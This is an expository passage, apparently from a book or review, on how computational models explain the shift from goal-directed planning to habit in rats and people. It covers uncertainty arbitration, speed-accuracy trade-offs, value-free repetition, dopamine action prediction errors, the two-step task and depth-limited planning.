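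## Cached values, tree search and why control might shift

A rat that plans can stop working for a food as soon as it no longer wants it, while a rat acting out of habit keeps working for it, so it is not obvious why practice should replace planning with habit. In an influential paper, *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain has two controllers, one that plans and one that looks up stored values, and uses whichever is likely to be more accurate at the time. Both pursue reward, and the stored values can sometimes be the better guide to it.

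### The lever and the magazine

Daw and colleagues reduced the standard rat experiment to two choices. The rat first chooses between pressing the lever and entering the food magazine, the recess where pellets arrive. If it enters the magazine, it finds nothing and the trial ends. If it presses the lever, a pellet drops into the magazine. It can then enter and eat, or press again and get nothing.

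In this model, the value of an action is the probability that it will eventually lead to a reward, provided that the animal chooses well afterwards. A model-based controller calculates it like this:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the learned probability that the action leads to state s′. "Max" takes the value of the best action available in that next state, and Σ adds up the results for all the states that might follow. A trial ends in a state with no further actions. The value of that state is the worth of the outcome, which is 1 for a pellet the rat wants and 0 for nothing. Daw and colleagues call this calculation tree search because the possible sequences branch out from the starting state.

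Once the rat knows the task, search gives pressing a value of 1, because pressing brings a pellet that the rat can eat by entering the magazine. If lithium chloride makes the pellet worthless, the value at the end of that branch becomes 0, and the next search gives pressing a value of 0 even though the rat has not pressed since.

A caching controller stores only the values of the actions. It learns them by temporal-difference learning, in the same way as the maze agent described earlier, except that each value now belongs to an action:

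δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

As before, δ is the prediction error, r is the reward, and α sets how far the stored value moves. The animal receives lithium away from the lever, so the controller gets no prediction error to correct the value of pressing.

Suppose α is 0.5, there is no discounting (γ is 1), and pressing delivers the unwanted pellets again. On the first trial, the rat presses and reaches a state whose best action still has a stored value of 1, so the value of pressing stays at 1. The value of entering the magazine then falls from 1 to 0.5. On the second trial, the value of pressing falls to 0.75. In an extinction test no pellets arrive, so the value of pressing falls equally in rats that dislike the pellets and rats that still like them. The two groups therefore press equally often, as habitual rats do.

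Cached values pass the standard test for habit. But *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) objects that model-free learning depends entirely on the value of past outcomes, whereas a habit should be independent of outcomes. A devaluation test in extinction can't distinguish a stored value from a plain stimulus-response bond, because both would give the same result.

### Choosing the more certain controller

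When the two controllers disagree, Daw and colleagues' model takes the value of each action from the controller that is less uncertain about it. Uncertainty here is the variance of the controller's estimate, which reflects ignorance of the true value, not chance in the rewards. A controller that has established that a press brings food exactly half the time has no uncertainty, even though nobody could predict whether the next press will bring food.

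Both controllers begin equally uncertain, but tree search learns more from the same experience. After one rewarded trial, it can connect pressing with the pellet and the pellet with eating, and so raise the values of both pressing and entering the magazine. Caching raises only the value of entering the magazine on that trial, and can't raise the value of pressing until the next one.

Search also makes errors that caching avoids. Most real situations have too many branches to examine completely, so a planner has to skip some, which makes its answer less accurate. Daw and colleagues modeled this as computational noise, extra variance that accumulates with every step of the search, while looking up a stored value adds hardly any.

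Both controllers' estimates always remain somewhat uncertain because, under the model's assumptions, the task may change without warning. Old experience gradually becomes less relevant, which limits how much useful evidence the animal can accumulate. Within that limit, training reduces the uncertainty caused by lack of experience, but it does not reduce the computational noise.

Some invented figures show how this can move control from search to caching. Let n be the number of experiences with an action that are still relevant, and suppose that the variances are:

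Search: 0.2/n + 0.005 × number of steps to the reward

Caching: 0.6/n

Entering the magazine when a pellet is waiting is one step from the reward, and pressing a lever is two. Suppose that n, the number of experiences, can't exceed 50, and that a rat with two levers has to divide those 50 between them.

| Action | n | Search variance | Caching variance | More certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing, early in training | 10 | 0.030 | 0.060 | Search |
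| Pressing, late in training | 50 | 0.014 | 0.012 | Caching |
| Entering the magazine, late in training | 50 | 0.009 | 0.012 | Search |
| Pressing one of two levers, late in training | 25 | 0.018 | 0.024 | Search |

Control of lever pressing shifts to cached values once n passes 40. Control of magazine entry would shift only if n passed 80, which it never does. With two levers, n stops at 25 for each, so pressing remains goal-directed however long training lasts.

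Daw and colleagues' simulations used fuller statistical versions of both methods and produced the same pattern. The prediction about two actions with two outcomes agrees with several of the rat experiments. The evidence about the magazine is weaker. In the experiment Daw and colleagues relied on, heavily trained rats entered the magazine less after devaluation, but the drop was significant only when the researchers combined the control group with two groups of rats that had brain lesions.

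These predictions also depend on how fast experience loses its relevance. If n could reach 100 in the example, caching would eventually take over in all three cases. The model can therefore accommodate exceptions, such as Hu and colleagues' finding that rats were insensitive to devaluation after many frequent rewards from two levers. But the model is hard to refute unless someone measures the noise and the forgetting independently.

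A more distinctive prediction concerns incentive learning. The usual explanation is that rats learn the devalued food's new value from a second taste. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that the second taste makes the search system's estimate of that value more certain, so control shifts back from caching to search. If they are right, rats without a working caching system should not need the second taste, whereas on the usual explanation they still should.

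### Whether better information is worth the delay

In Daw and colleagues' model, the tree search runs even when cached values end up controlling the response. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, point out that this doesn't explain why responses become faster with practice. In their own model, the animal checks the cached values first and searches only if the likely improvement is worth the time.

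The benefit of a search is the value of perfect information, or VPI, which is how much the agent can expect to gain from learning an action's exact value. The cost is the reward that the agent could have earned while it was thinking. The agent searches if:

VPI > R̄ × τ

R̄ is the average reward per unit of time and τ is the time that the search takes.

Exact information is useful only if it might change the choice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pressing has an average cached value of 0.6 and entering the magazine first has a value of 0.4. Early in training, the true value of pressing is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.6 or 1. If the agent searches and finds that it is 0.2, it gains 0.2 by switching to the magazine. In the other two cases it presses anyway and gains nothing. The expected gain from searching is therefore a third of 0.2, or about 0.067. If the agent earns 0.1 units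 of reward a second and a search takes half a second, it forgoes 0.05 units by searching, so the search is worthwhile. Later in training, the agent may have narrowed the value of pressing to between 0.5 and 0.7. No value in that range would make it switch, so it stops searching.

Keramati and colleagues ran simulated agents through the lever-and-magazine task for either 40 or 240 trials before devaluing the food. The agents with 40 trials were still searching and immediately became much less likely to press. Those with 240 trials had stopped searching after about 100 and at first pressed as before. The devaluation did not prompt a search, because it left the cached values unchanged. As the extinction test went on without food, average reward fell and the cached values of the two actions drew closer together. The agents eventually began to search again and adjusted their behavior. The model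 predicts that a habitual animal will become slower and more goal-directed during a long extinction test.

The model also explains several findings about reaction times. In one experiment, people learned by trial and error whether to respond to each of two symbols, and then the rule reversed. They took longer to start responding while learning each rule than after they had learned it, but the movement itself took the same time throughout. In other experiments, people took longer to respond when they had more options, and practice removed the difference. The simulated agents showed both effects, but their delay grew in proportion to the number of options, while people's grew with its logarithm. The model also fits the early observation that rats look back and forth less at a choice point as they learn a maze.

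Both models predict that a rat with two equally good levers will remain goal-directed. In Keramati and colleagues' model, this is because the cached values of the levers overlap, so exact information could still change the choice. If one lever is clearly better, the overlap disappears and a habit forms. They compared their predictions for long training with those of Daw and colleagues and of Dickinson's rate-correlation theory:

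| What the rat can choose | Rate correlation | Uncertainty | Speed and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rewarded action | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two actions, same outcome | Habit | Either | Goal-directed |
| Two actions, different outcomes of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Two actions, different outcomes of clearly unequal value | Habit | Goal-directed | Habit |

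The second and fourth rows could distinguish between the theories, but only if both actions are available at the same time. Holland's experiment with two levers and a single food doesn't meet this condition, because the rats were trained and tested on each lever separately.

An animal also loses more food by pausing to search when food arrives often. The model could therefore explain the results of Hu and colleagues, whose rats became insensitive to devaluation only after both many rewards and a high rate of reward. Many rewards would reduce the benefit of searching, and a high rate would increase the food lost during the search. Garr and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, although their rats on the sparser schedule may have been slow to learn what pressing produced.

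One weakness of the speed-accuracy model is that it assumes search always gives the right answer. At the start of an unfamiliar task, the agent has little knowledge to search, yet in the model it searches anyway because its cached values are so uncertain. Keramati and colleagues reply that this stage is short, and that animals can often see much of what they need to know.

They also proposed an experiment to distinguish their model from Daw and colleagues'. A rat first learns, with moderate training, to find food in one arm of a T-shaped maze. The experimenter places it directly in that arm a few times, with food present only at random. This makes the results of a plan less certain without giving the rat any practice at the junction. Finally, the rat starts from the opposite end of the maze, where going to the old place requires the opposite turn. On the speed-accuracy account, it should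 still head for the old place. If it repeats its old turn, uncertainty about the plan must have shifted control to habit.

### The role of planning costs

The two models disagree about when an animal should stop planning, but both give it a reason to shift to habit only if planning introduces error or takes time. If the computational noise in the worked example were zero, search would have a variance of 0.2/n and caching 0.6/n, so search would be more certain at every stage of training. If search took no time, the right-hand side of Keramati and colleagues' inequality would be zero, and any possible benefit would justify searching. Daw and colleagues say that their real reason for having two controllers is that the complete calculation is intractable.

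Besides time, Keramati and colleagues mention energy, limited working memory and the difficulty of thinking about more than one thing at once as possible drawbacks of planning. A taxi driver, for example, can steer and change gear out of habit while planning a route. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) likewise describe the competition between habit and planning as a trade-off between benefits and drawbacks.

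Some evidence from people supports the idea that planning requires limited mental resources. According to Dolan and Dayan, people normally mix model-based and model-free control in a two-stage choice task, but model-free control becomes much stronger when they do a second demanding task at the same time. This shows that a shortage of mental resources can reduce planning, but not that the same shortage causes habits in a rat whose only task is to press a lever.

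The lever task is a difficult case for both models because it requires so little planning. The food is two steps away, and looking two steps ahead should be fast and fairly accurate. The real task may be larger than the diagram, since a rat in a box can also groom, explore or rest, and has to decide again every second or so. Alternatively, the brain may apply a general rule suited to harder problems. Both explanations are plausible, but Daw and colleagues chose the amount of noise in their simulations rather than measuring it in rats. Keramati and colleagues call this noise ad hoc, although they too had to assume how long each step of a search takes.

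The same point might help explain why overtraining so rarely produces habits in people. If people can plan a keypress for a snack quickly and accurately, under both models they could remain goal-directed after several days of practice. Researchers could test this by varying how hard it is to plan while keeping the amount of practice the same. Daw and colleagues predicted that greater mental demands during a task would discourage search, and noted that nobody had tried this in animal devaluation experiments.

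### One system instead of two

Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, produced a shift towards habit without choosing between two controllers. Their model always plans a few steps ahead and then uses a stored value for everything beyond:

Q(s, a) = discounted reward expected from the next three actions + γ³ × V(the state after them)

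Three actions are just enough to go to the lever, go to the magazine and eat. The model learns V, the long-run value of a state, by temporal-difference learning. It keeps the relative weight of planning and stored value fixed throughout training.

The simulated agents trained for between 1 and 40 half-hour sessions on an interval schedule averaging thirty seconds. Okitsu and Sakai then changed the value of the food from 1 to −1. This devaluation had less effect on agents that had trained for more sessions. To check that the agents were not simply relearning during the test, the researchers also froze all learning after training and compared pressing with and without the devaluation, and the effect still shrank with more training.

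Their explanation is that the model learns what follows each single step fairly quickly but needs many sessions to learn long-run value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next three actions add 0.1 to the value of pressing and nothing to the value of waiting. Early in training, the stored part of both values is 0. Devaluing the food removes the 0.1, and since moving to the lever takes some effort, the agent stops pressing. After long training, the stored part might be 0.5 for pressing and 0.3 for waiting. Devaluation then lowers the value of pressing from 0.6 to 0.5, still above 0.3, so the agent keeps pressing.

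An animal could therefore seem to switch between systems when a single calculation has come to rely more on its stored part. This removes the need for an arbitrator, the mechanism that decides which controller to use. Planning is still limited, because a model that could search indefinitely would not need a stored value at the end of its search. The limit is now a fixed search depth, which Okitsu and Sakai set by hand.

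Their model also reproduced some effects of food-predicting signals on lever pressing, so it was not designed only to imitate habit. But the habit simulations had only one rewarded lever, so they do not show whether adding a second lever with a different food would preserve sensitivity to devaluation, as it often does in rats.

### Results the accounts struggle with

The difference between ratio and interval schedules is among the better-supported findings about rats, but the two-controller models do not address it. In the lever-and-magazine task, every press followed by a visit to the magazine earns food, so there is no schedule to vary. Okitsu and Sakai included an interval schedule but did not compare it with a ratio schedule. Dickinson's theory was built to explain this difference, though it has other difficulties.

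Bouton doubts whether existing reinforcement-learning models can explain why a habit formed in one box gives way to goal-directed pressing in another. Daw and colleagues' model could do so if the rat stores separate values for each box but uses the same model of what levers do in both. In a new box, the rat would have no experience on which to base cached values, so search would take over. When the rat returned to the old box, its cached values would be as certain as before, and the habit would return. This explanation depends heavily on the assumption that the rat uses the same model in both boxes. If the rat were equally unsure whether levers work the same way in the new box, search would lose its advantage.

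Keramati and colleagues' model is harder to reconcile with Bouton's heavily trained rats, which were habitual again when they returned to the first box after extinction in a second. The rats had gone so long without food that their average reward should have been low, so they would have missed little reward by taking time to plan. Under the model, they would fail to resume planning only if they kept a separate average for each box, or if their cached values were so distinct that no new information could change the choice.

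A surprising meal in the home cage also made habitual rats goal-directed. Dolan and Dayan suggest that unforeseen events may create uncertainty that brings back model-based control. That would fit Daw and colleagues' account if the meal made the rat doubt its old experience at the lever, although their simulations include no such effect. Keramati and colleagues note that a full animal should lose less by waiting than a hungry one, and extending their model this way could explain why a meal encourages planning. It would not explain why a single session with a different kind of pellet had the same effect, since those rats had plenty of time to get hungry again before the test.

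The effect of predictable rewards is harder to assess. Bouton's rats formed habits when every tone brought food but not when only half of them did, and he thinks it is unclear whether existing models can account for this. Randomness in the rewards does not itself count as uncertainty in Daw and colleagues' model. But estimating a probability near one half takes more observations than estimating one near 1 to the same precision. Irregular food would therefore make both controllers' estimates less certain, and would probably affect the slower learner more. Only a simulation of Bouton's procedure could show whether this effect is large enough to explain his results.

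Predictable timing seems to hinder habit formation. In *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats*, Lin, Nishikawa and colleagues (2020) note that behaviour resists becoming habitual on fixed-interval schedules, and suggest that tracking the interval may require goal-directed control. Daw and colleagues' model could treat each moment of the interval as a separate state. The rat would then have less experience of each state, as it does with two levers, and tree search would keep its advantage. But the model can fit many different outcomes if a theorist is free to choose the states after seeing the result.

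The speed at which some habits form is another difficulty for these models. Vandaele and colleagues found in one experiment that when the arrival of a lever signalled each trial, rats' pressing for sugar became habitual between the first and fifth sessions. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, rats that had also been exposed to alcohol took eight weeks to form a habit on a ratio schedule. The five presses required in each trial can't explain the difference, even if they make planning noisier, because rats stayed goal-directed under the same requirement when the lever was permanently available. Nothing in the published versions of these models makes a noticeable signal favour caching.

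People can adjust their use of a habit quickly. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026), Wagner, Frölich and colleagues gave 60 people 600 milliseconds to press the key for each target. In some blocks the targets repeated a twelve-step sequence. Sometimes two targets appeared together, one with an 80% chance of reward and the other with 20%, and the next step of the sequence could match either. People relied on the practised sequence when it led to the better target and suppressed it when it led to the worse one. Models in which the habit grew with repetition fitted their choices better than models in which its strength was constant.

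Wagner and colleagues suggest that the brain may learn which balance of control suits each context and reuse it when it recognises that context. It would then have little to calculate before each response. This could explain how people adjust within a 600-millisecond deadline, and perhaps why a rat's habit returns when the rat is put back in the box where the habit formed. It doesn't explain how the brain learns the right balance, though uncertainty or what is lost by delaying might guide that learning.

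## How practised plans become cheaper to carry out

In the two-controller models described so far, planning takes as much computation after a thousand trials as after ten, and habits take over because stored values become good enough to replace it. Practice could also make behaviour faster and easier in other ways, not all of which would make it a habit. An animal might repeat a response because it has made it so often, without storing any value for it. It might also select a whole series of movements at once, search fewer steps ahead, or become better at planning.

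### Repetition without value

Thorndike's law of exercise held that a connection grows stronger the more often an animal uses it. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without Values*, built a computational model of habit on the same idea. A simple rule of this kind is:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[c − H(s, a)]

H(s, a) is the habit strength of action a in situation s, and α is the learning rate. The value of c is 1 if the animal has just taken that action and 0 if it has taken a different one. Suppose α is 0.1 and the habit strength of pressing a lever starts at 0. One press raises it to 0.1, a second to 0.19, and ten presses to about 0.65, whether or not the animal receives any food pellets.

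This system can't work out which action is worth taking. A goal-directed system has to do that, and the habit system strengthens whatever the animal then does. If the goal-directed system keeps choosing the same action in the same situation, the habit system learns to copy it. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, describe a model that combines the two systems in a weighted sum. In simplified form:

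D = m × G + (1 − m) × H

D is the overall drive towards an action, G is its goal-directed value, H is its habit strength, and m is the weight on the goal-directed system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that devaluation has reduced G for pressing to 0, while G for resting is 0.3.

| Stage of training | m | H for pressing | H for resting | D for pressing | D for resting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
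| Early | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Late | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

The heavily trained rat presses while the lightly trained one rests. Miller and colleagues also simulated a task in which action A brought a reward half the time and action B never did. After 1,000 trials, the reward probabilities swapped. The goal-directed system soon favoured B, but the habit system kept favouring A until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some time.

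Cached values would produce similar results in a devaluation test, but Miller and colleagues have another reason to prefer repetition as the explanation for habits. Damage to different brain regions can disrupt either habits or goal-directed actions while leaving the other mostly intact, whereas model-based and model-free learning seem to use largely the same regions, most of them associated with goal-directed action. They therefore place both kinds of learning in the goal-directed system and propose that habits don't depend on values.

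The model also reproduces the effect of reward schedules on habits, which the two-controller models did not address. To do this, it makes m vary with how strongly reward depends on the action. It may therefore face some of the same difficulties as Dickinson's theory, since Garr and colleagues found that a stronger correlation between pressing and food did not make rats more goal-directed.

### A dopamine signal for unexpected actions

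Researchers call the bracketed term in the habit rule, c − H, an action prediction error. It is large when an animal does something unusual for the situation and shrinks as the action becomes expected. Bogacz (2020), in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, proposed that some neurons signal this error by releasing dopamine, a chemical messenger better known for signalling reward prediction errors.

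In his model, the habit system's expectation also helps the animal choose:

P(a | R, s) ∝ P(R | a, s) × P(a | s)

The last term is how often the animal takes action a in situation s. The term before it is the goal-directed system's estimate of how likely the action is to bring the desired reward, R. Suppose a mouse has turned left on 80% of its visits to a junction and right on the other 20%. If it puts the chance of reward at 0.4 on the left and 0.6 on the right, multiplying the two terms gives 0.32 for left and 0.12 for right, so it turns left out of habit. If its estimates are 0.1 and 0.9, the products are 0.08 and 0.18, and it turns right. A habit therefore has most influence when the goal-directed system has little reason to prefer one action over another.

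In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in mice. Each mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a burst of tones, and then went to a port on the left or right for water, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. In the ventral striatum, near the front of the brain, dopamine followed reward as a reward prediction error should. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site.

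This signal behaved like an action prediction error in several ways. It declined as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in speed and turning angle. It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, although the movement was familiar. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change the signal.

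Greenstreet and colleagues then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice became more likely to choose the side opposite the stimulated hemisphere. The stimulation did not bias choices on the trial in which it was given, and the mice did not come to prefer places where they received it. It seems to have strengthened the link between sound and movement without making the movement more rewarding. Stimulation when the outcome arrived did not shift the mice's choices.

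A learning system that uses only action prediction errors could not have learned the task. A beginner goes left and right about equally often after each sound, so repetition strengthens both responses equally. In the researchers' simulations, the repetition system alone stayed at chance, a reward-based system alone learned the task, and the two together learned it faster. The simulated reward-based system gradually lost its preferences for particular actions once rewards were predictable, and control passed to the repetition system. No arbitrator compared the two systems, unlike in the uncertainty-based model of Daw and colleagues.

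Control shifted in a similar way in the mice. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but it increasingly disrupted choices once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time. Destroying the tail of the striatum before training slowed learning and lowered the best performance the mice reached.

These experiments provide strong evidence that repetition has its own teaching signal. They provide weaker evidence about habit, defined as insensitivity to devaluation, because the main experiments did not test whether trained mice would keep responding for water they no longer wanted. They also studied the tail of the striatum, while most habit research has studied the dorsolateral striatum. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that movement-related dopamine may work the same way there, but did not test this.

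### Separating repetition from reward in people

*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* cites questionnaire studies in which people reliably repeated behaviour such as a morning routine or a way of getting to work. But people usually repeat what has worked for them, so everyday behaviour cannot show whether repetition has an effect of its own.

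In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Stephan Nebe and colleagues designed two tasks to separate the effects of repetition and reward. In one, they varied how often people chose an option independently of how much reward it gave. In the other, people followed instructions about what to choose and received no reward for any choice. Training lasted four or five days. A journal accepted the study plan in advance.

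Options that people had chosen more often in training produced stronger habits in the later test. Nebe and colleagues conclude that habits may form without external reward. People in the unrewarded task might have found it satisfying to follow instructions correctly, but this would not explain why frequency mattered in the other task, where the researchers varied reward separately from frequency.

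The same people also completed four established tasks: two devaluation tests, a contingency degradation test and a task meant to measure model-free learning. The researchers found no evidence that the measures of habit overlapped, and none was related to the habits people reported in daily life. Either the tasks measure different things, or they measure individuals too imprecisely to show a relationship. Either way, a tendency to repeat frequent choices is not yet good evidence that a person would ignore devaluation.

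*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* also concludes that repetition alone strengthened a habit. In its model, the habit was a whole practised sequence of actions rather than separate actions.

### Sequences that run as one action

William James suggested that in a practised series of movements, finishing one movement triggers the next. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, combine this idea with goal-directed choice by proposing that practice joins movements into a sequence, which the goal-directed system then selects as if it were a single action. A rat might join approaching the lever, pressing it, going to the food magazine and putting its head in. Once the sequence starts, the rat makes each movement without checking what the previous one achieved.

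Learned sequences of actions make planning easier because they leave fewer options to compare. A rat with two options at each of four steps has sixteen possible combinations to evaluate. If it has already formed two useful sequences, it can compare just those two. But it then evaluates only the result of each whole sequence, so it may miss a change that affects one of the steps.

Balleine and Dezfouli's main evidence that a goal can control a whole sequence of actions is a 2009 experiment by Sean Ostlund and colleagues. Rats pressed two levers, and the order of the presses determined which food they received. When the researchers devalued one food, the rats performed the sequence for that food less often. Breaking the link between one sequence and its food had a similar effect. But neither change affected the number of presses on each lever, counted separately.

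The experiment shows that the rats had learned what each order of presses produced. This is hard to explain by repetition alone, because a sequence strengthened only by repetition should not weaken when its food loses value. The experiment does not show that the individual presses were habits. Each lever belonged to both sequences, so a rat that switched from "left, right" to "right, left" would press each lever as often as before.

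The theory can also explain why an overtrained rat keeps pressing a single lever. Balleine and Dezfouli describe a study that separated presses followed by a visit to the magazine from presses that were not. Devaluation reduced pressing overall, but it had less effect on presses followed by a visit, which made up a larger share of pressing for the devalued food than for the valued one. In another study, overtrained rats became more sensitive to devaluation as an extinction test went on, perhaps because the press-and-visit sequence was breaking up.

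But if pressing the lever and visiting the food magazine form a sequence that earns a pellet, devaluing the pellet should reduce the whole sequence, as it did in Ostlund's experiment. Balleine and Dezfouli reply that devaluing an outcome has no effect if the outcome belongs to a response inside the sequence rather than to the sequence itself. They may be right, but unless researchers can establish beforehand where a sequence begins and ends, the theory can fit either result.

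Garr and Delamater, in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity* (2019), tested a clearer prediction. If a rat selects a sequence to reach a goal but then carries it out automatically, it should hesitate before starting a sequence for a devalued food but complete it at the usual speed. Their rats had to press a left lever and then a right one for a pellet. Any other pair of presses earned no pellet and led to a longer wait. One group of 28 rats trained for 20 days and another of 27 for 60 days. Each rat then ate its fill of either the pellets it had earned or a different kind before each five-minute extinction test.

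By the end of training, the 60-day group was more accurate and varied its sequences less. But both groups performed the correct sequence less often after eating their fill of the pellets that sequence had earned. Three times as much practice had therefore made the behaviour more automatic but not habitual.

After devaluation, the 20-day rats were slower to start the sequence but not reliably slower to finish it, which fits the theory. The 60-day rats were slower to finish it but not reliably slower to start, the opposite of the prediction. The researchers suggest that with long practice, rats come to think of the food mainly near the end of the sequence. Their analysis did not directly test whether the change in timing differed between the groups, so this suggestion is less secure than the finding that both groups remained goal-directed.

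People, too, can become skilled at an action without it becoming habitual. In *Two facets of automaticity*, people whose practised movements were faster and more consistent were less likely to respond habitually after devaluation. The researchers replicated this result in a preregistered study. Automatic behaviour can still be habitual, however. *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training* notes that when the arrival of a lever prompts rats to press it five times, as in the experiments by Vandaele and colleagues, the pressing soon becomes automated and relatively insensitive to devaluation.

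### The two-step task

Much of the research on planning in people uses a game that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. A person first chooses between two pictures, A and B. Choosing A usually leads to a second pair of pictures, X, and occasionally to another pair, Y. Choosing B usually leads to Y and occasionally to X. In a typical version, the common transition happens 70% of the time and the rare one 30%. The person then chooses a picture from the second pair and either wins a reward or doesn't. The chances of winning change gradually throughout the game, so the person has to keep learning.

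Model-free and model-based learners respond differently to rare transitions. Suppose someone chooses A, unexpectedly reaches Y and gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again because A was followed by a reward, while a model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B because B leads to Y more often.

| Previous trial | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|
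| Common transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

A model-based learner calculates the value of A as:

Q(A) = 0.7 × best value at X + 0.3 × best value at Y

Researchers usually fit people's choices with a mixture of the two methods:

Q = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

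A w of 1 means purely model-based choice, and a w of 0 means purely model-free choice. Suppose the best picture at X is worth 0.4 and the best at Y is worth 0.8. The model-based values are then 0.52 for A and 0.68 for B. If the model-free values are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, someone with a w of 0.8 will favour B, and someone with a w of 0.2 will favour A. Most people seem to use a mixture of the two.

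Action sequences complicate this interpretation. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, pointed out that a person might choose both keypresses at the start. Someone who had just won by pressing left and then right might repeat "left, right" as a unit, even if a rare transition brought up a different pair of pictures this time. This would look model-free if only first choices were analysed.

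According to Balleine and Dezfouli's review, people who repeated their first keypress after a win also tended to repeat the second, even when it now applied to different pictures. They responded in under about 380 milliseconds when they completed the old sequence, and in more than about 440 when they did not. Rats learned to do the same in a version of the task with levers. A model in which a planner chose between single actions and sequences explained both species' choices better than a mixture of model-based and model-free learning.

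Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare raised a broader objection in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020). They found that people who received more detailed instructions made almost entirely model-based choices. They also showed in simulations that a purely model-based learner can appear to mix model-based and model-free control if it has the wrong model of the task, and they found evidence that many people do misunderstand the task. For example, someone who believes that choosing A directly improves the odds of winning at the second stage would choose A again after a rare transition and a win, because of a mistaken plan rather than a cached value.

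A low w is therefore uncertain evidence of model-free control and even weaker evidence of habit, because it can also reflect a practised sequence, a misunderstanding or a rule of thumb. The task can still show that experience or time pressure changes how people choose, but researchers need other evidence to say what has changed.

### Searching a few steps ahead

An animal does not have to choose between searching all the way to a reward and not searching at all. In Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, the planner works out the next few steps and uses a cached value for everything beyond them:

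Q(s, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ × Q_habit(s′, a′)

The planner predicts k rewards, r₀ to rₖ₋₁, and the state that follows, s′. It then adds the cached value of the best action in s′ to those rewards. If k is 0, it relies entirely on cached values. If k is large enough to reach the end of the task, it plans the whole task. Okitsu and Sakai's model of rats used the same kind of calculation with k fixed at three. Keramati and colleagues proposed that people adjust k to the time and mental resources they have.

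They tested this by adding a third stage to the two-step task. Each second-stage choice led commonly to one final state and rarely to another, and only one of the four final states held a reward at any time. The reward stayed there for about five trials and then moved. The layout meant that a state reached by a rare second transition was easier to reach from the other second-stage pair. After a win, people who searched to different depths should therefore make different first choices on the next trial:

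| Transitions on the winning trial | Full planning | One step, then cached values | Cached values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice and another fifteen had 700 milliseconds. At the first stage, both groups used a mixture of full planning and one-step planning, and neither seemed to rely on cached values alone. The group with less time relied more on one-step planning (p < 0.01). People who relied more on one-step planning at the first stage also tended to rely more on cached values at the second.

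The people under time pressure did more than cut their search short. No reward was available one step ahead, so without cached values they would have had no reason to prefer either first choice. But the groups were small, and this interpretation depends on people having understood the game. The experiment also changed how much time people had, not how much they had practised.

Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, offer a theory of why practice might have a similar effect. Cached values are uncertain, and searching further postpones the point at which the planner has to rely on them. If a cached value has variance σ² and each step of delay multiplies it by γ, its contribution to the total variance after k steps is:

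γ²ᵏ × σ²

With γ at 0.9 and σ² at 1, this is 0.66 after two steps and 0.53 after three. In Keramati's earlier speed-accuracy model, the animal weighs the benefit of searching against the reward lost to the delay. In this model, it does so before every further step. Experience makes cached values more certain, so extra steps bring less benefit and the search becomes shorter.

Experience can also help an agent search in the right direction. Sezener and colleagues simulated an agent starting in the middle of a seven-by-seven grid, with a goal in one corner. Without experience, it searched almost evenly in all directions. When it had rough value estimates cached from ten random walks starting in each square, it searched mainly towards the goal. The agent still planned, but the cached values made its planning more efficient.

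If rats plan this way, devaluation should affect an action only when they search far enough ahead to reach the food. A rat that looked only one step ahead might refuse to enter the magazine for a food it disliked, yet still press the lever that delivers it. Researchers could test this by lengthening the chain of actions between the lever and the food while keeping the amount of practice the same.

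### Planning that withstands distraction

Practice can also make planning depend less on concentration. A second demanding task usually makes people's choices less model-based. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) tested whether this still happened once people knew the game well.

On the trials with a distraction, two digits flashed above the first pair of pictures. One digit had the larger value, but the other was usually printed larger. People had to remember both digits while they played, because they then had to say which side had shown the larger value or the larger print. One group of 22 people played both with and without this distraction on three consecutive days. Another group of 23 played without it for two days and first encountered it on the third.

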